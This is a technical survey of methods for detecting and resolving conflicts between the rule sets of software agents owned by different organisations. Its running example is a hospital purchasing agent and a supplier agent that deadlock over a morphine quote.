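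Chopra and Singh also consider a customer that will pay only after receiving the goods and a merchant that will send the goods only after receiving payment, which results in deadlock. If each may go first or wait, the pair passes the test, but both could still decide to wait. If an agent can't change its mind after deciding to wait, the test is reliable only if the agents' choices happen to fit together. Chopra and Singh suggest that the designer remove some choices, for instance by making a willing merchant always send the goods first. When the agents have different owners, no single designer can do this, so the owners would have to agree on who goes first.

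### Designing one law for everyone

Karpas and colleagues propose two standards for a social law. Under rational robustness, every agent follows some plan that would achieve its goal if it were alone, and all of them must succeed regardless of the order in which their actions occur. Under adversarial robustness, an agent must succeed even if all the others obey the law but try only to obstruct it.

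Robust compatibility resembles the adversarial standard, since a partner can comply and still be deliberately unhelpful. But it requires only that each agent has one good strategy, whereas Karpas and colleagues require every plan that would work alone to succeed among other agents. Their agents also commit to a plan in advance and can adapt only by waiting. *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) extended the approach to agents that can plan again when something goes wrong, which brings it closer to a comparison of strategies.

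A larger difference is that Karpas and colleagues had in mind agents that need to keep out of each other's way, such as the technicians. Each technician could repair its machines alone, but H can't buy anything without a seller. To cover cases like H's, Karpas and colleagues let an agent plan as if whatever it is waiting for will arrive, and then check whether that assumption is justified. H would plan as if S will send a binding quote, and the check would look for a situation in which S doesn't.

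Social laws also have a single author, which makes compatibility much easier to achieve. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents in opposite corners of a grid of four squares, each trying to reach the other's corner. They collide if they enter the same square. They arrive safely if a law requires both to move clockwise, or both to move anticlockwise. But suppose the agents have different owners, and one owner chooses the clockwise law while the other chooses the anticlockwise law. If both agents set off at once, they collide on their first move. Checking each rule set separately would not have revealed the danger, because each law works when both agents follow it.

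### Interface automata

Software engineers have a similar problem when they connect components written by different teams. Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001, describe each component by the order in which it accepts inputs and produces outputs. In *Interface-based Design 3*, Henzinger gives the example of a file that a program must open before reading and close afterwards. A program that opens, reads and closes the file is compatible with the file's interface, but one that opens it twice in a row is not, because the interface does not accept a second "open" at that point. A state in which one component sends something the other can't accept is called an error state.

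Two components are compatible if some environment would keep them out of all error states. The environment is everything outside the pair, which for H and S includes the hospital's wards. Suppose H passes on every change that a ward makes to an order, but S can't accept a change after dispatching the goods. If the wards never changed an order after dispatch, the agents would avoid this error, so H and S are compatible in this sense. The combined interface includes that restriction on the wards, so the hospital learns both that the agents are compatible and what its wards must not do.

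This definition is optimistic because a single helpful environment is enough. Lüttgen and Vogler's *Richer Interface Automata with Optimistic and Pessimistic Compatibility* also studies a pessimistic version, in which no environment may lead the components into an error state. H and S would fail it because a ward could change an order too late. A hospital might accept the optimistic result if it can control its wards, but should otherwise insist on pessimistic compatibility.

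Under either definition, however, H and S are compatible for buying morphine, provided the wards change nothing. H asks for a quote, S accepts the request but doesn't send one, and neither sends a message that the other can't accept. Interface automata detect such messages, but not a task that never gets done. T addresses the same problem in the definition of weak compatibility.

### What a quote commits the supplier to

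Every trace so far has assumed that H and S agree on what counts as a binding quote. Chopra and Singh (2008), in *Constitutive Interoperability*, offer a way to test such assumptions. They define a message's meaning by the commitments it creates, regardless of its format. In their notation, C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) means that the debtor *x* is committed to the creditor *y* to bring about *q* if *p* happens. For example, a merchant's offer might create C(merchant, customer, pay, goods), which commits the merchant to send the goods if the customer pays.

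Two agents are interoperable if, once all messages in transit have arrived, the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor expects. A customer who takes a quote as a promise to sell is not interoperable with a merchant who doesn't, even if their software exchanges the message perfectly. The debtor may recognise more commitments than the creditor expects. For example, a merchant who commits to sending both the goods and a receipt is interoperable with a customer who expects only the goods.

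The agents must also agree on what fulfils a condition. If the customer counts cash as payment but the merchant accepts only credit cards, the customer will hand over cash and wait for goods that the merchant doesn't believe it owes. In another of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant sells only to adults and treats payment by credit card as proof of age. A customer who expects to pay by card and also give a date of birth can deal with this merchant, because the merchant will recognise its commitment by the time the customer relies on it. If the customer thinks the card is enough but the merchant also wants a date of birth, the two agents are incompatible.

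H2 depends on the agents agreeing about what their messages mean. If H treats every message labelled "quote" as binding but S means some of them as estimates, H may place an order believing that it has obeyed H2 when it hasn't. A trace that relied on H's interpretation would then appear to prove that the rules are compatible when it doesn't. It therefore makes sense to compare what the messages mean before comparing what the rules allow.

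Agreeing on what messages mean is not enough to make two agents compatible. Chopra and Singh deliberately leave out rules about when an agent may or must send a message, such as a merchant's policy of shipping only after payment. H1, H2 and S1 are all rules of this kind, so H and S could agree on the meaning of every message and still never complete a morphine order. According to *Generalized commitment alignment* (2015), the method also lets commitments from different transactions interfere with one another, which could affect a hospital that has several orders open with the same supplier.

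### The logic of normative systems

Another line of research treats rules as deletions from a model of everything that could happen. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) use such a model in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*. It consists of states connected by transitions, each labelled with the agent that causes it. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions. Forbidding a transition restricts only the agent that would cause it, so the labels identify which agents the rules bind. A normative system must also leave at least one permitted transition from every state, so that the agents can always continue legally.

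Two owners' rule sets can each meet this requirement alone but fail it when combined. Suppose H has asked for a morphine quote, and only two things can happen next: H names the patient or S gives the quote. The hospital's rules forbid only naming the patient, and the supplier's rules forbid only giving the quote. Together they forbid both, so the agents have no permitted way to continue.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, provide a formal language for statements about such maps. Let η be the combined rules of both agents, let *t* mean that the task is complete, and let ◇ mean "eventually". Then:

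- P_η ◇*t* means that the agents eventually complete the task on at least one path that obeys η.
- O_η ◇*t* means that they eventually complete it on every path that obeys η.

The formula with P corresponds to weak compatibility. The formula with O is stronger than robust compatibility, because it requires the task to succeed however the agents act within their rules. Robust compatibility lies between the two, since each agent needs only one strategy that works. Expressing it requires a logic of what an agent can achieve whatever the others do, and it is usually harder to compute. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge combine such a logic with deontic logic in *Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL*.

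Adding a rule can only delete paths from the map, so it may destroy weak compatibility but can never create it. For robust compatibility, the effect depends on whose rule it is. A new rule for H can only reduce H's choice of strategies, but a new rule for S, such as a duty to give binding quotes, can help H by removing ways for S to obstruct the purchase. Owners may therefore be able to make weakly compatible rule sets robustly compatible by adding rules, but if the sets are not even weakly compatible, someone has to relax a rule.

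### Bad faith and bad bargains

Even robust compatibility covers only partners that follow their rules. Ågotnes and colleagues mention that agents may break a rule out of self-interest, by accident (perhaps because they never received the message announcing it), or for no rational purpose, as a computer virus might.

The damage from breaking a rule depends on which agents break it. In one of their examples, four agents share a printer, two scanners and three computers, and each must release its equipment after getting everything it needs. One agent needs the printer and a computer, and another needs the printer and a scanner. The other two each need a scanner, and one of them also needs a computer. If only the two printer users comply, the others can hold both scanners forever. But if either of the others complies too, everyone eventually gets a turn, whatever the fourth agent does. In a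 purchase between two agents, both must comply, because H can't replace S with a more obedient partner halfway through an order.

An agent may also have reasons for disobeying. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system's managers should distinguish trolls from agents whose disobedience suggests that a rule needs reform. Both would face sanctions, but the managers would exclude the trolls from the reform process. H can't find out which kind of partner it has by comparing rule sets beforehand.

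A partner can also act in bad faith without breaking any rule. If S has a day to answer each message, it can take the full day every time, so a purchase that should take minutes may take a week. The rule sets of H and S can be robustly compatible even if the two agents share no goals, because the definition already allows for a partner that complies as unhelpfully as possible.

Agents can also complete a task but do badly at it. Fernandez and colleagues measure how much each agent can gain under a social law. They calculate *E*, the benefit an agent could expect under the law if the others stuck to some default behaviour, such as doing nothing. The law is α-robust if every agent obtains at least the fraction α of its own *E* when all of them obey the law and each follows its best plan for acting alone. The guaranteed benefit is therefore α × *E*. A speed limit of 10 miles an hour for self-driving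 cars would make α high, because the cars would rarely obstruct one another, but *E* low, because every trip would be slow. With invented figures, a strict law with α = 0.95 and *E* = 20 guarantees a benefit of 19, while a looser one with α = 0.6 and *E* = 50 guarantees 30.

Neither weak nor robust compatibility includes such a measure. None of H's three rules limits the price, so H could pay three times the usual rate for paracetamol while still obeying every rule and completing its task.

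## Finding conflicts by matching rules and solving constraints

To find conflicts automatically, a program needs rules in a form it can compare. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes a procedure that checks whether two rules apply to the same action. It uses existing methods for matching expressions that contain blanks and for finding numbers that satisfy a list of conditions.

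In this procedure, each rule has five parts:

- a modality: O for an obligation, F for a prohibition or P for a permission;
- a bearer, identified by its name and its role;
- an action, with variables for any details the rule leaves open;
- constraints on those variables, such as X < 120;
- an active period, with a start and an end.

Variables begin with capital letters and fixed values with small ones. For example, a buyer might have to pay the seller within five ticks of a shared clock. If the sale takes place at time T, the rule is:

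O_Buyer pay(Seller, Price), active from T + 1 to T + 5

The system adds this rule when the sale happens, so an agent's rule set can change as agents act. If the bearer is a variable, the rule binds every agent that the variable could stand for.

### Matching two rules

Unification is a way of finding values for variables that make two expressions identical. Suppose one rule forbids agents to share any information with agent ag1, and another requires them to share the item info1 with everyone. Their actions are:

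share(Info, ag1)

share(info1, X)

Replacing Info with info1 and X with ag1 turns both into share(info1, ag1), so both rules apply to that action. But share(info1, X) and share(info2, ag1) do not unify, because no replacement can make info1 equal to info2. Actions with different names, such as "share" and "delete", never unify.

The procedure reports a conflict between a prohibition and an obligation if:

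1. their bearers and actions unify;
2. some values satisfy the constraints of both rules at once;
3. their active periods overlap.

It applies the same tests to a prohibition and a permission, so it also flags the avoidable cases that Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer called inconsistencies. Each comparison is usually quick. Kollingbaum and colleagues assume a unification algorithm that always finishes in time proportional to the length of the expressions, and they use a standard software library for the constraints.

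In their main example, an agent deploys a sensor, s1, on a grid. One rule requires the agent to deploy it within one rectangle, and another forbids deploying it within a different rectangle.

| Coordinate | Obligation | Prohibition | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 50 | 5 to 60 | 10 to 50 |
| Y | 5 to 45 | 15 to 40 | 15 to 40 |

The bearers unify because they are variables, and the actions unify too. Positions such as X = 20, Y = 30 satisfy both sets of constraints. If the rules are in force at the same time, the procedure reports a conflict. Curtailment, a repair method from the same researchers, would then narrow one of the rules to remove the overlap.

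### When an obligation leaves a choice

This alarm is justified only if the agent must deploy the sensor at every position in the first rectangle. If the coordinates are whole numbers, that means 1,681 positions, which would be a strange requirement for one sensor. A more natural reading is that the agent must choose one position. Under that reading, the rules do not conflict, because the agent can meet the obligation at any of 615 positions outside the prohibited area, such as X = 20, Y = 10.

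Kollingbaum and colleagues use a procedure that takes a variable to cover every permitted value. This suits prohibitions and permissions, but they concede that obligations are "conventionally existential", meaning that the agent has to perform the action once, with one of the possible values.

Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007) explain in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints* that changing this would affect other parts of the method. The method splits any rule containing "or" into separate rules. A permission to move to a position below 10 or to position 15 can safely become two permissions. But if an obligation to move to one or the other became two obligations, the agent would have to do both. The paper leaves such obligations to future work, but mentions another system, SCIFF, that already treats them as giving the agent a choice.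 If an event must happen at some time between 0 and 10 but must not happen after 5, SCIFF can narrow the required time to between 0 and 5.

Active periods can cause false alarms in the same way. Suppose the buyer must pay between T + 1 and T + 5, but its bank forbids payments until T + 2. The periods overlap, so the procedure reports a conflict, although the buyer can pay at T + 4.

A better test asks whether the prohibitions rule out every way of fulfilling the obligation. Let A be the set of actions that would fulfil it, and let F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ be the sets of actions that the prohibitions forbid. The procedure reports a conflict if A shares even one action with one of these sets. If the agent may choose, however, there is a conflict only if

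A ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

The prohibitions have to be tested together, like the three limits on S's delivery day. If a second rule forbade deploying the sensor where Y is below 15 and a third forbade it where Y is above 40, the agent would have nowhere to put the sensor, even though any two of the three prohibitions would still leave it somewhere.

### Conflicts that depend on domain axioms

Unification compares actions by name, so it misses indirect conflicts. To find them, Kollingbaum and colleagues add domain axioms of the form

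φ → φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

This means that doing φ consists of doing all the actions on the right. If a rule governs φ, the procedure copies the rule to each of those actions. It then applies any further axioms that fit and tests each copy for conflicts.

The 2007 paper gives the example of a research grant. The contract forbids the lead researcher's agent to claim any expenses except staff costs and travel, and forbids everyone to publish the data. The agent needs an outside service to analyse the data. A public organisation offers to do this for free but requires publication, while a company keeps the data private but charges a fee.

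The procedure finds a conflict with the public service immediately, because the contract forbids publication. It finds none with the company at first, because the contract doesn't mention paying. It finds one only when someone adds the axiom that paying for something eventually amounts to claiming it. The duty to pay the fee then implies a duty to claim it, which the contract forbids.

Without that axiom, the checker would approve the company's service, and the researcher would discover the problem when the bill arrived. But the axiom could also be wrong. If the university paid such fees from a general fund, nobody would need to claim them from the grant, and the checker would report a conflict that doesn't exist. The procedure can't check its axioms, so its result depends on whether they were written correctly.

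Even a correct axiom can cause a false alarm, because the procedure copies prohibitions the same way it copies obligations. Suppose H must not order by email and, under an axiom, ordering by email amounts to placing an order and sending an email. The procedure would derive that H must not place any order, which would conflict with a duty to order morphine today. But H could satisfy both rules by ordering through the supplier's website. Olson and colleagues' principle that a prohibition extends only to more specific actions would prevent this mistake.

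### Using an ontology

Writing a separate axiom for every connection is laborious. Software can infer many of them from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records how things and categories relate. If the ontology states that morphine is an opioid and that all opioids are controlled drugs, the software can infer that rules about controlled drugs apply to morphine.

An ontology can also help identify who a rule applies to. Santos and colleagues describe an algorithm, OnCheckIn, that passes rules down through an organisation. In their example, a permission to issue a call for papers passes from a university to one of its institutes, then to the institute's professors, and finally to a professor named John.

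OWL-POLAR is a rule language built on the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies. To check whether two rules conflict, its software constructs a situation in which both are in force and clash. A program called Pellet then checks whether that situation is consistent with the ontology. If it is, the conflict could occur. The software can also detect idle rules, which either never come into force or expire as soon as they do.

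Because OWL-POLAR constructs the situation itself, it can find a conflict between general rules before any real case arises. The method in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) needs data about particular individuals. It can't detect a conflict between two rules that apply to everyone in a building until the data include someone inside. The paper suggests generating fictional individuals in every relevant combination, but says this is not ideal.

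OWL-POLAR's check always finishes, but Santos and colleagues report that it is intractable in the worst case, so it can take impractically long as the ontology and rules grow. A related application, POLAR Agent, therefore concentrates on the activities that matter most to an organisation's goals. It ranks them by how often they appear in plans for reaching a goal, how many resources it takes to reach the goal from there, and how likely they are to succeed. Both systems compare only two rules at a time.

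### Why matching misses the deadlock

The morphine purchase shows why this matters. H1 forbids H to send out patient data. H2 can take the form of a prohibition on ordering that ends when a binding quote arrives. S1 forbids S to give that quote until it knows who the patient is. The procedure compares these rules in pairs:

| Pair | Why the procedure reports no conflict |
|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | Both are prohibitions, and they concern different actions |
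| H1 and S1 | H and S are different bearers |
| H2 and S1 | H and S are different bearers |

No two of these rules conflict, so each result is correct, but the purchase is still impossible.

If H also had a duty to order morphine today, the procedure would report a conflict, because H2 forbids ordering until a quote arrives and the two rules overlap in time. This report would not be useful, because the procedure would report the same conflict for paracetamol, even though S can send a quote for it at once and H can then place the order.

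Ignoring the bearers would bring back the false alarm about H3 and S2, which concern separate copies of the same message. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) describes a better solution, which lets users specify that two actions exclude each other whoever performs them, or only if the same party performs both. Keeping and deleting would belong in the first category if H and S shared a single record, and in the second if they had separate copies. But the tool would still miss the morphine deadlock, because it also looks for pairs of incompatible actions.

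Kollingbaum and colleagues let some rules pass from one agent to another. In the research example, the duty to report an experiment can create a duty for a subcontractor to analyse the data, which may conflict with the subcontractor's own prohibitions. Their approach would help if H could delegate a duty to S, but asking for a quote doesn't oblige S to give one.

The procedure could find the deadlock if H's checker treated S's rule as a fact about the world. This would require two axioms: ordering morphine involves getting a binding quote from S, and getting that quote involves naming the patient. The first axiom would replace H2. A duty to order morphine would then lead to a duty to name the patient, which H1 forbids. The checker would not report a conflict for paracetamol, because S gives quotes for it without knowing the patient.

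This approach would require someone to write new axioms for each supplier, and it would raise a false alarm if H could buy the morphine elsewhere. The result would also look like a conflict between H's own rules, so the hospital might not realise that the supplier could solve the problem by relaxing S1.

### Checking all the rules together

A program might compare only rules with the same bearer and action, because testing every possible group of rules is impractical. This shortcut would also miss the deadlock, because it would never group H's rules with S's.

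A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can instead check all the rules at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses one for rules that require or forbid a response within a set time after some event. Its software translates all the rules into a formula and checks whether any trace, or sequence of events over time, satisfies it.

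One of their checks closely resembles the test for weak compatibility. The user describes a desired outcome, and the software looks for a trace that achieves it without breaking any rule. In one example, a care robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and must leave the patient within 15 minutes of calling. The robot can obey both rules, but not if it also has to stay with the patient for 30 minutes after the fall.

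The morphine purchase has the same structure, with a delivery as the desired outcome. Feng and colleagues wrote their rules for single systems, but the solver could handle two agents if each event's name identified who acted, as in "H names the patient" or "S gives a quote". Someone would have to write H2 and S1 directly in the underlying logic, because they specify what must happen before an event, and the rule language specifies what must happen after one. If no suitable trace existed, the software could use the solver's proof to identify the rules responsible. Those would not include H3 and S2, which play no part in the deadlock.

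The software is also better at handling obligations that leave a choice of when to act. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes, but after ten minutes another rule forbids it from opening them for the next 20. It can still open them in the last ten minutes, so the rules don't conflict. If the prohibition lasts 30 minutes, it covers all the remaining time and the robot can't comply. Feng and colleagues look for cases like this, in which one or more prohibitions cover all the available time.

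*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) used the same software to check a patient-monitoring system. It found a conflict that arises if a patient's new consent settings take effect while the system is tracking them outdoors. The system must stop tracking to respect the new settings, but must keep tracking to meet its monitoring goal. Comparing the rules without considering the order of events could easily miss this conflict.

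Feng and colleagues tested their approach on nine systems, including a care robot and software that checks data-processing agreements against European privacy law. Teams that included a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist wrote 233 rules, with between 15 and 39 for each system. The rules contained 62 problems, including conflicts, redundant rules and gaps. The rule writers also co-authored the paper, although they did not develop the method. The method misses some conflicts that depend on the situation, because it checks only for cases where prohibitions block a required response.

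Researchers have also begun to use solvers to check rules for agents based on language models. *MANTRA* (2026) compares two formal descriptions of how one such agent should use its tools. It uses the Z3 solver to search for a trace, up to a fixed length, that one description allows and the other does not. The descriptions can require actions in a particular order, such as checking the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to collect an item. H2 likewise requires a quote before an order.

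A similar search could look for a trace that proves H and S weakly compatible. If it found none, a longer trace might still prove it, unless the owners had agreed on a maximum length for the exchange.

These results also depend on translating the rules accurately into logic. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) took rules written in the language that Feng and colleagues use and translated them for a different solver, cvc5. The two solvers sometimes disagreed, which helped reveal errors in the original translation. One error came from not distinguishing variables that had the same name. Before their agents start working together, two owners who plan to rely on a finding of "no conflict" could therefore have the rules translated twice, independently, and investigate any disagreement.

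## Deciding which rule gives way

Even an accurate translation can cause a false alarm if it leaves out which rules take precedence. Suppose the hospital's purchasing manual requires H to name the ward on every morphine order, while its privacy policy forbids H to name wards to suppliers. H can't obey both rules. But if the privacy policy also contains the sentence "the purchasing manual takes precedence", the ban doesn't apply to morphine orders, so H can obey every rule that applies and there is no conflict.

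A permission can settle a clash in the same way. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2020) describes a shop worker who must go to work every weekday but may take a day off if he asks in advance. Joyce doesn't count this as a conflict, because the permission overrides the duty.

A checker therefore needs the priorities among the rules as well as the rules themselves. Otherwise, it reports conflicts that the priorities already resolve. If the priorities it uses are wrong, it can miss a real conflict because it ignores a rule that still binds the agent.

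### Three legal maxims

Rule books often leave their priorities unstated. Lawyers have three maxims for such cases, and researchers on multi-agent systems have borrowed them.

| Maxim | Which rule prevails | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lex posterior | The later one | The date of each rule |
| Lex superior | The one from the higher authority | The rank of each rule's author |
| Lex specialis | The more specific one | Which rule covers the narrower range of cases |

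Joyce illustrates lex specialis with two rules of etiquette from the philosopher John Horty. One forbids eating with the fingers, and the other requires it for asparagus. Nobody knows who issued these rules or when, but the asparagus rule is plainly an exception to the general one.

The maxims can conflict. If the hospital's board wrote the privacy policy in 2023 and the pharmacy wrote the purchasing manual in 2026, the manual's rule on morphine orders is both later and more specific, but the policy comes from a higher authority. The hospital then has to rank the maxims too. Ranking rules by their authors' authority, as OpenAI's chain of command does for instructions to its models, puts lex superior (the higher authority's rule prevails) first.

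A ranking also cannot change the facts. In the earlier delivery example, the drivers' rota, the security contract and the pharmacy's receiving hours left S no day to deliver morphine. If the receiving hours ranked lowest, S could satisfy the other two rules by delivering on Tuesday, but nobody would be at the pharmacy to take the delivery.

### Narrowing a rule instead of dropping it

The losing rule often needs to give way only in part. Curtailment narrows one rule until it no longer overlaps with the other, and leaves the rest in force. In Joyce's example, an agent should work from 09:00 to 17:00 and take a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00. Curtailing the work rule leaves work from 09:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 17:00, so the agent can obey both rules. Curtailing the lunch rule would eliminate it, because the whole break falls within working hours. Someone therefore has to decide which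 rule prevails before either is curtailed.

The hospital's privacy policy would become "never name a ward to a supplier, except on a morphine order", and a checker could test the edited rules in the usual way. But Olson and colleagues point out that a long chain of edits, with all their dependencies, is hard to maintain. If the hospital later dropped the manual's rule, someone would have to remember to remove the exception from the privacy policy.

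### A calculus in which later statements prevail

Olson and colleagues' own method leaves each rule as its author stated it and recomputes what follows from the rules when a new one is added. They call it a defeasible calculus, meaning that new information can cancel a conclusion. The calculus attaches a time to every statement, then applies their principle for extending a rule to more general or more specific actions unless a later statement contradicts the result.

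The order of the statements can change which rule gives way. Suppose a woman tells her brother not to cook vegetables, and afterwards tells him to help cook them. He must now help, but the ban still covers other ways of cooking vegetables. If she gives the same two instructions in the opposite order, the ban completely cancels his duty to help.

Olson and colleagues call lex specialis, the principle that the more specific rule prevails, a "red herring". If the brother must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables in the morning, he can obey both rules by cooking something else, so the narrower rule only seems to override the broader one. When two statements do contradict each other, the calculus follows the later one, regardless of which is more specific.

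The calculus lets a later rule cancel an earlier one that conflicts with it. This suits the case it models, a person who changes her mind in conversation, but it suits a rule book less well. If a parent first says that asparagus may be eaten with the fingers and then bans eating with the fingers in general, the calculus cancels the asparagus exception. Lawyers commonly presume instead that a later general rule does not repeal an earlier, narrower one unless its author clearly meant it to. A checker has to apply whichever convention the author of the rules intended.

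### Sorting the rules by colour

Joyce's dissertation, which appeared online in 2025, offers a method that can use any of the three maxims:

1. Draw a point for every rule, and a line between any two rules that conflict.
2. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The rules of each colour then form a group without conflicts.
3. Score each colour by how often its rules outrank the rules they conflict with.
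4. Keep the rules of the best colour, and add any others that don't conflict with them.
5. Either discard the remaining rules or curtail them.

The score depends on the maxim. (Joyce's printed formula for lex posterior rewards the earlier rule, so anyone using it would have to reverse it.)

The method also draws on argumentation theory by treating rules as arguments that attack one another. Joyce proves that the best colour always forms an "admissible" group, meaning that its members don't attack each other and that they counter every attack from outside. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because all attacks in Joyce's model are mutual, so every rule counters its own attackers. Any group without internal conflicts is then admissible, however unimportant its rules.

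Colouring can even overturn the priorities it should apply. Andy must keep company information confidential, but must share information about a joint project with a partner firm. He must also answer the phone at once, but must serve customers at the till between 10:00 and 11:00. Suppose his employer ranks sharing above confidentiality, and the phone above the till. A valid colouring may group confidentiality with the phone, and sharing with the till. Each group then contains one rule that should prevail and one that should give way, so Andy gets one conflict wrong whichever group he follows. The method ties these unrelated conflicts together because it chooses the colours before it uses the ranks.

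Joyce tested the versions without curtailment on sets of 16 rules with randomly placed conflicts, and mostly counted how many rules survived. Real conflicts aren't random, and which rules survive matters more than how many. The method would also miss three-way conflicts, such as S's delivery problem, because each line joins only two rules.

### When the rules have different owners

These methods all assume that somebody can rank the rules. For the morphine purchase, the ranking would have to cover both H1, which forbids H to send out patient data, and S1, which forbids S to give a quote until it knows the patient. A short argument suggests that the maxims can't provide one:

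1. A maxim can settle which rule gives way only if both owners have reason to accept the ranking it produces.
2. A later rule prevails because a single legislator has changed its mind. A new rule from the supplier is no sign that the hospital has changed its mind.
3. A higher rule prevails because both authors belong to one hierarchy. Neither the hospital's board nor the supplier's outranks the other.
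4. A more specific rule prevails because the people it affects agree that it is an exception. The supplier didn't write S1 as an exception to H1, which it may never have seen.
5. So no maxim settles whether H1 or S1 gives way.

If the owners used the maxims anyway, either of them could win a dispute under lex posterior by reissuing its rule, or under lex specialis by rewording its rule more narrowly.

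Numerical weights don't help either. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give each rule of a simulated cleaning robot a weight, from 1 for keeping rooms clean to 40,000 for preventing injuries. The robot can suspend a rule for a time, with a penalty proportional to the rule's weight. This works because one designer chose all the weights. If a hospital gives a rule a weight of 200 and a supplier gives another a weight of 5, the two numbers have no common unit, and each owner would gain by inflating its own weights. Olson and colleagues likewise consider conflicts only within a single set of norms, and leave merging the norms of different people and institutions to future work.

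The weak point in the argument is its assumption that nothing has authority over the two owners, when the law often does. If a statute required suppliers to record the patient for every sale of a controlled drug, it would outrank the hospital's privacy policy. A contract can specify whose rules prevail on which subject, and an online marketplace can impose a ranking as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare such arrangements to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a shared framework.

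This reply works when a common framework exists and covers the disputed point. But the law might allow the hospital to disclose the patient's identity, and allow the supplier to insist on knowing it, without requiring either. H1 and S1 would then both stand. A contract may contain only a procedure for settling disputes, which Reid and colleagues class as a means of recovery after something has gone wrong, whereas a static check needs the answer beforehand. And in open environments, as they describe them, agents meet without any central authority.

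Similar conflicts arise in automated telecoms networks. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, an Internet-Draft by Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), gives the example of one instruction that caps a mobile cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second and another that demands more than 8. The draft lists three remedies: refuse the request, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule. Janz and colleagues consider a coordinator that can impose priorities dependable, but they doubt that this approach scales to many agents with conflicting preferences. They find coordination hardest when an agent and the equipment's management system are peers and can both change the equipment. Another individual draft on the IETF's document site combines the policies of several organisations and sends any remaining conflicts to a procedure between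 peers rather than to a higher authority.

The argument therefore allows priorities between owners, but only if they come from outside the two rule sets. A checker should record the source of each priority, such as a statute or a clause in a contract. If no source binds both owners, the checker should report the clash as unresolved.

### Satisfying both policies

Owners who can't agree which rule gives way can look for actions that satisfy both, which researchers call policy reconciliation. *Two Policies, One Exchange*, the company VIStology's account of its research for the US Army, describes two messaging servers whose owners wrote their policies separately. In the simpler version, each server applies its own policy, and a message gets through only if both allow it. In the fuller version, one server asks for the other's policy, computes a policy that satisfies both and sends it back, and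 both servers enforce it.

The servers did this successfully, but the published example was easy because one policy was stricter than the other, and the reconciled policy was the stricter one. VIStology acknowledges that the 2011 paper gave no general algorithm and never defined when reconciliation is impossible. Each server also had to share its whole policy, which a hospital or a supplier might refuse to do.

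Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a design proposal dated 24 April, aims to avoid that disclosure. It is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they go ahead. Under the proposal, when one organisation's agent calls another organisation's tool, the call goes through only if both organisations' policies allow it, so that neither side can override the other. Within a single set of policies, the toolkit does use rank. According to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, a prohibition in a parent policy still applies after any merger with other policies.

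Under the proposal, the agent can send signed claims about its own limits along with its request. These cover the purposes it may act for, the countries in which others may process its data and the highest level of trust at which it may operate. Software on the tool's side checks the claims and its own policy, and returns one of four codes if it refuses:

- `agent_policy_deny`: the agent's side forbids the call.
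- `tool_policy_deny`: the tool's side forbids the call.
- `policy_conflict`: each side allows the call on its own terms, but the terms are incompatible.
- `policy_unavailable`: the software could not evaluate a policy, for instance because a request timed out.

The rules could conflict if the hospital allowed H to share data only for treatment and the supplier accepted data only for billing. The refusal includes an identifier and a short message, which must not reveal any details of the rule. Staff at the two organisations can look up the identifier in their own logs and contact each other to resolve the conflict. Microsoft concedes that refusals may still be hard to understand and that resolving them depends on this contact.

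The proposal is not yet part of the toolkit. In June 2026, Microsoft's index of design decisions still listed it as "proposed", meaning under review, rather than "accepted", meaning implemented. It depends on a scheme for verifying agents' identities across organisations, which had the same status. GitHub records show that a contributor had offered a related module in March in which the most restrictive policy takes precedence. The toolkit itself is a public preview, and *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites no production deployments.

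### When refusing breaks a rule

Like the procedure in Somoza's draft, the intersection rule is safe for prohibitions but not for obligations. Suppose the hospital gives H a new duty to obtain a binding quote for morphine by noon, and S is the only supplier. H can word its request in two ways:

| Request | Hospital's policy | Supplier's policy | Code returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote for morphine, no patient named | Allows | Forbids | `tool_policy_deny` |
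| Quote for morphine, patient named | Forbids | Allows | `agent_policy_deny` |

By noon, H has failed in its duty, even though the software handled each request correctly. The policy-conflict code never appears, because one side's rules are enough to forbid each request. H cannot tell from either refusal that every possible request would fail.

If the second request is checked on the supplier's side, the patient's name has already reached the supplier by the time the refusal comes back, and H has broken H1. The hospital would have to stop the request before it left, as Microsoft proposes for limits on where data may go.

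H needs an action that both policies allow and that also fulfils its duty, just as weak compatibility requires a trace that also completes the task. No such action exists here. Microsoft's software could not detect this from the agent's claims, because those claims have no field for obligations.

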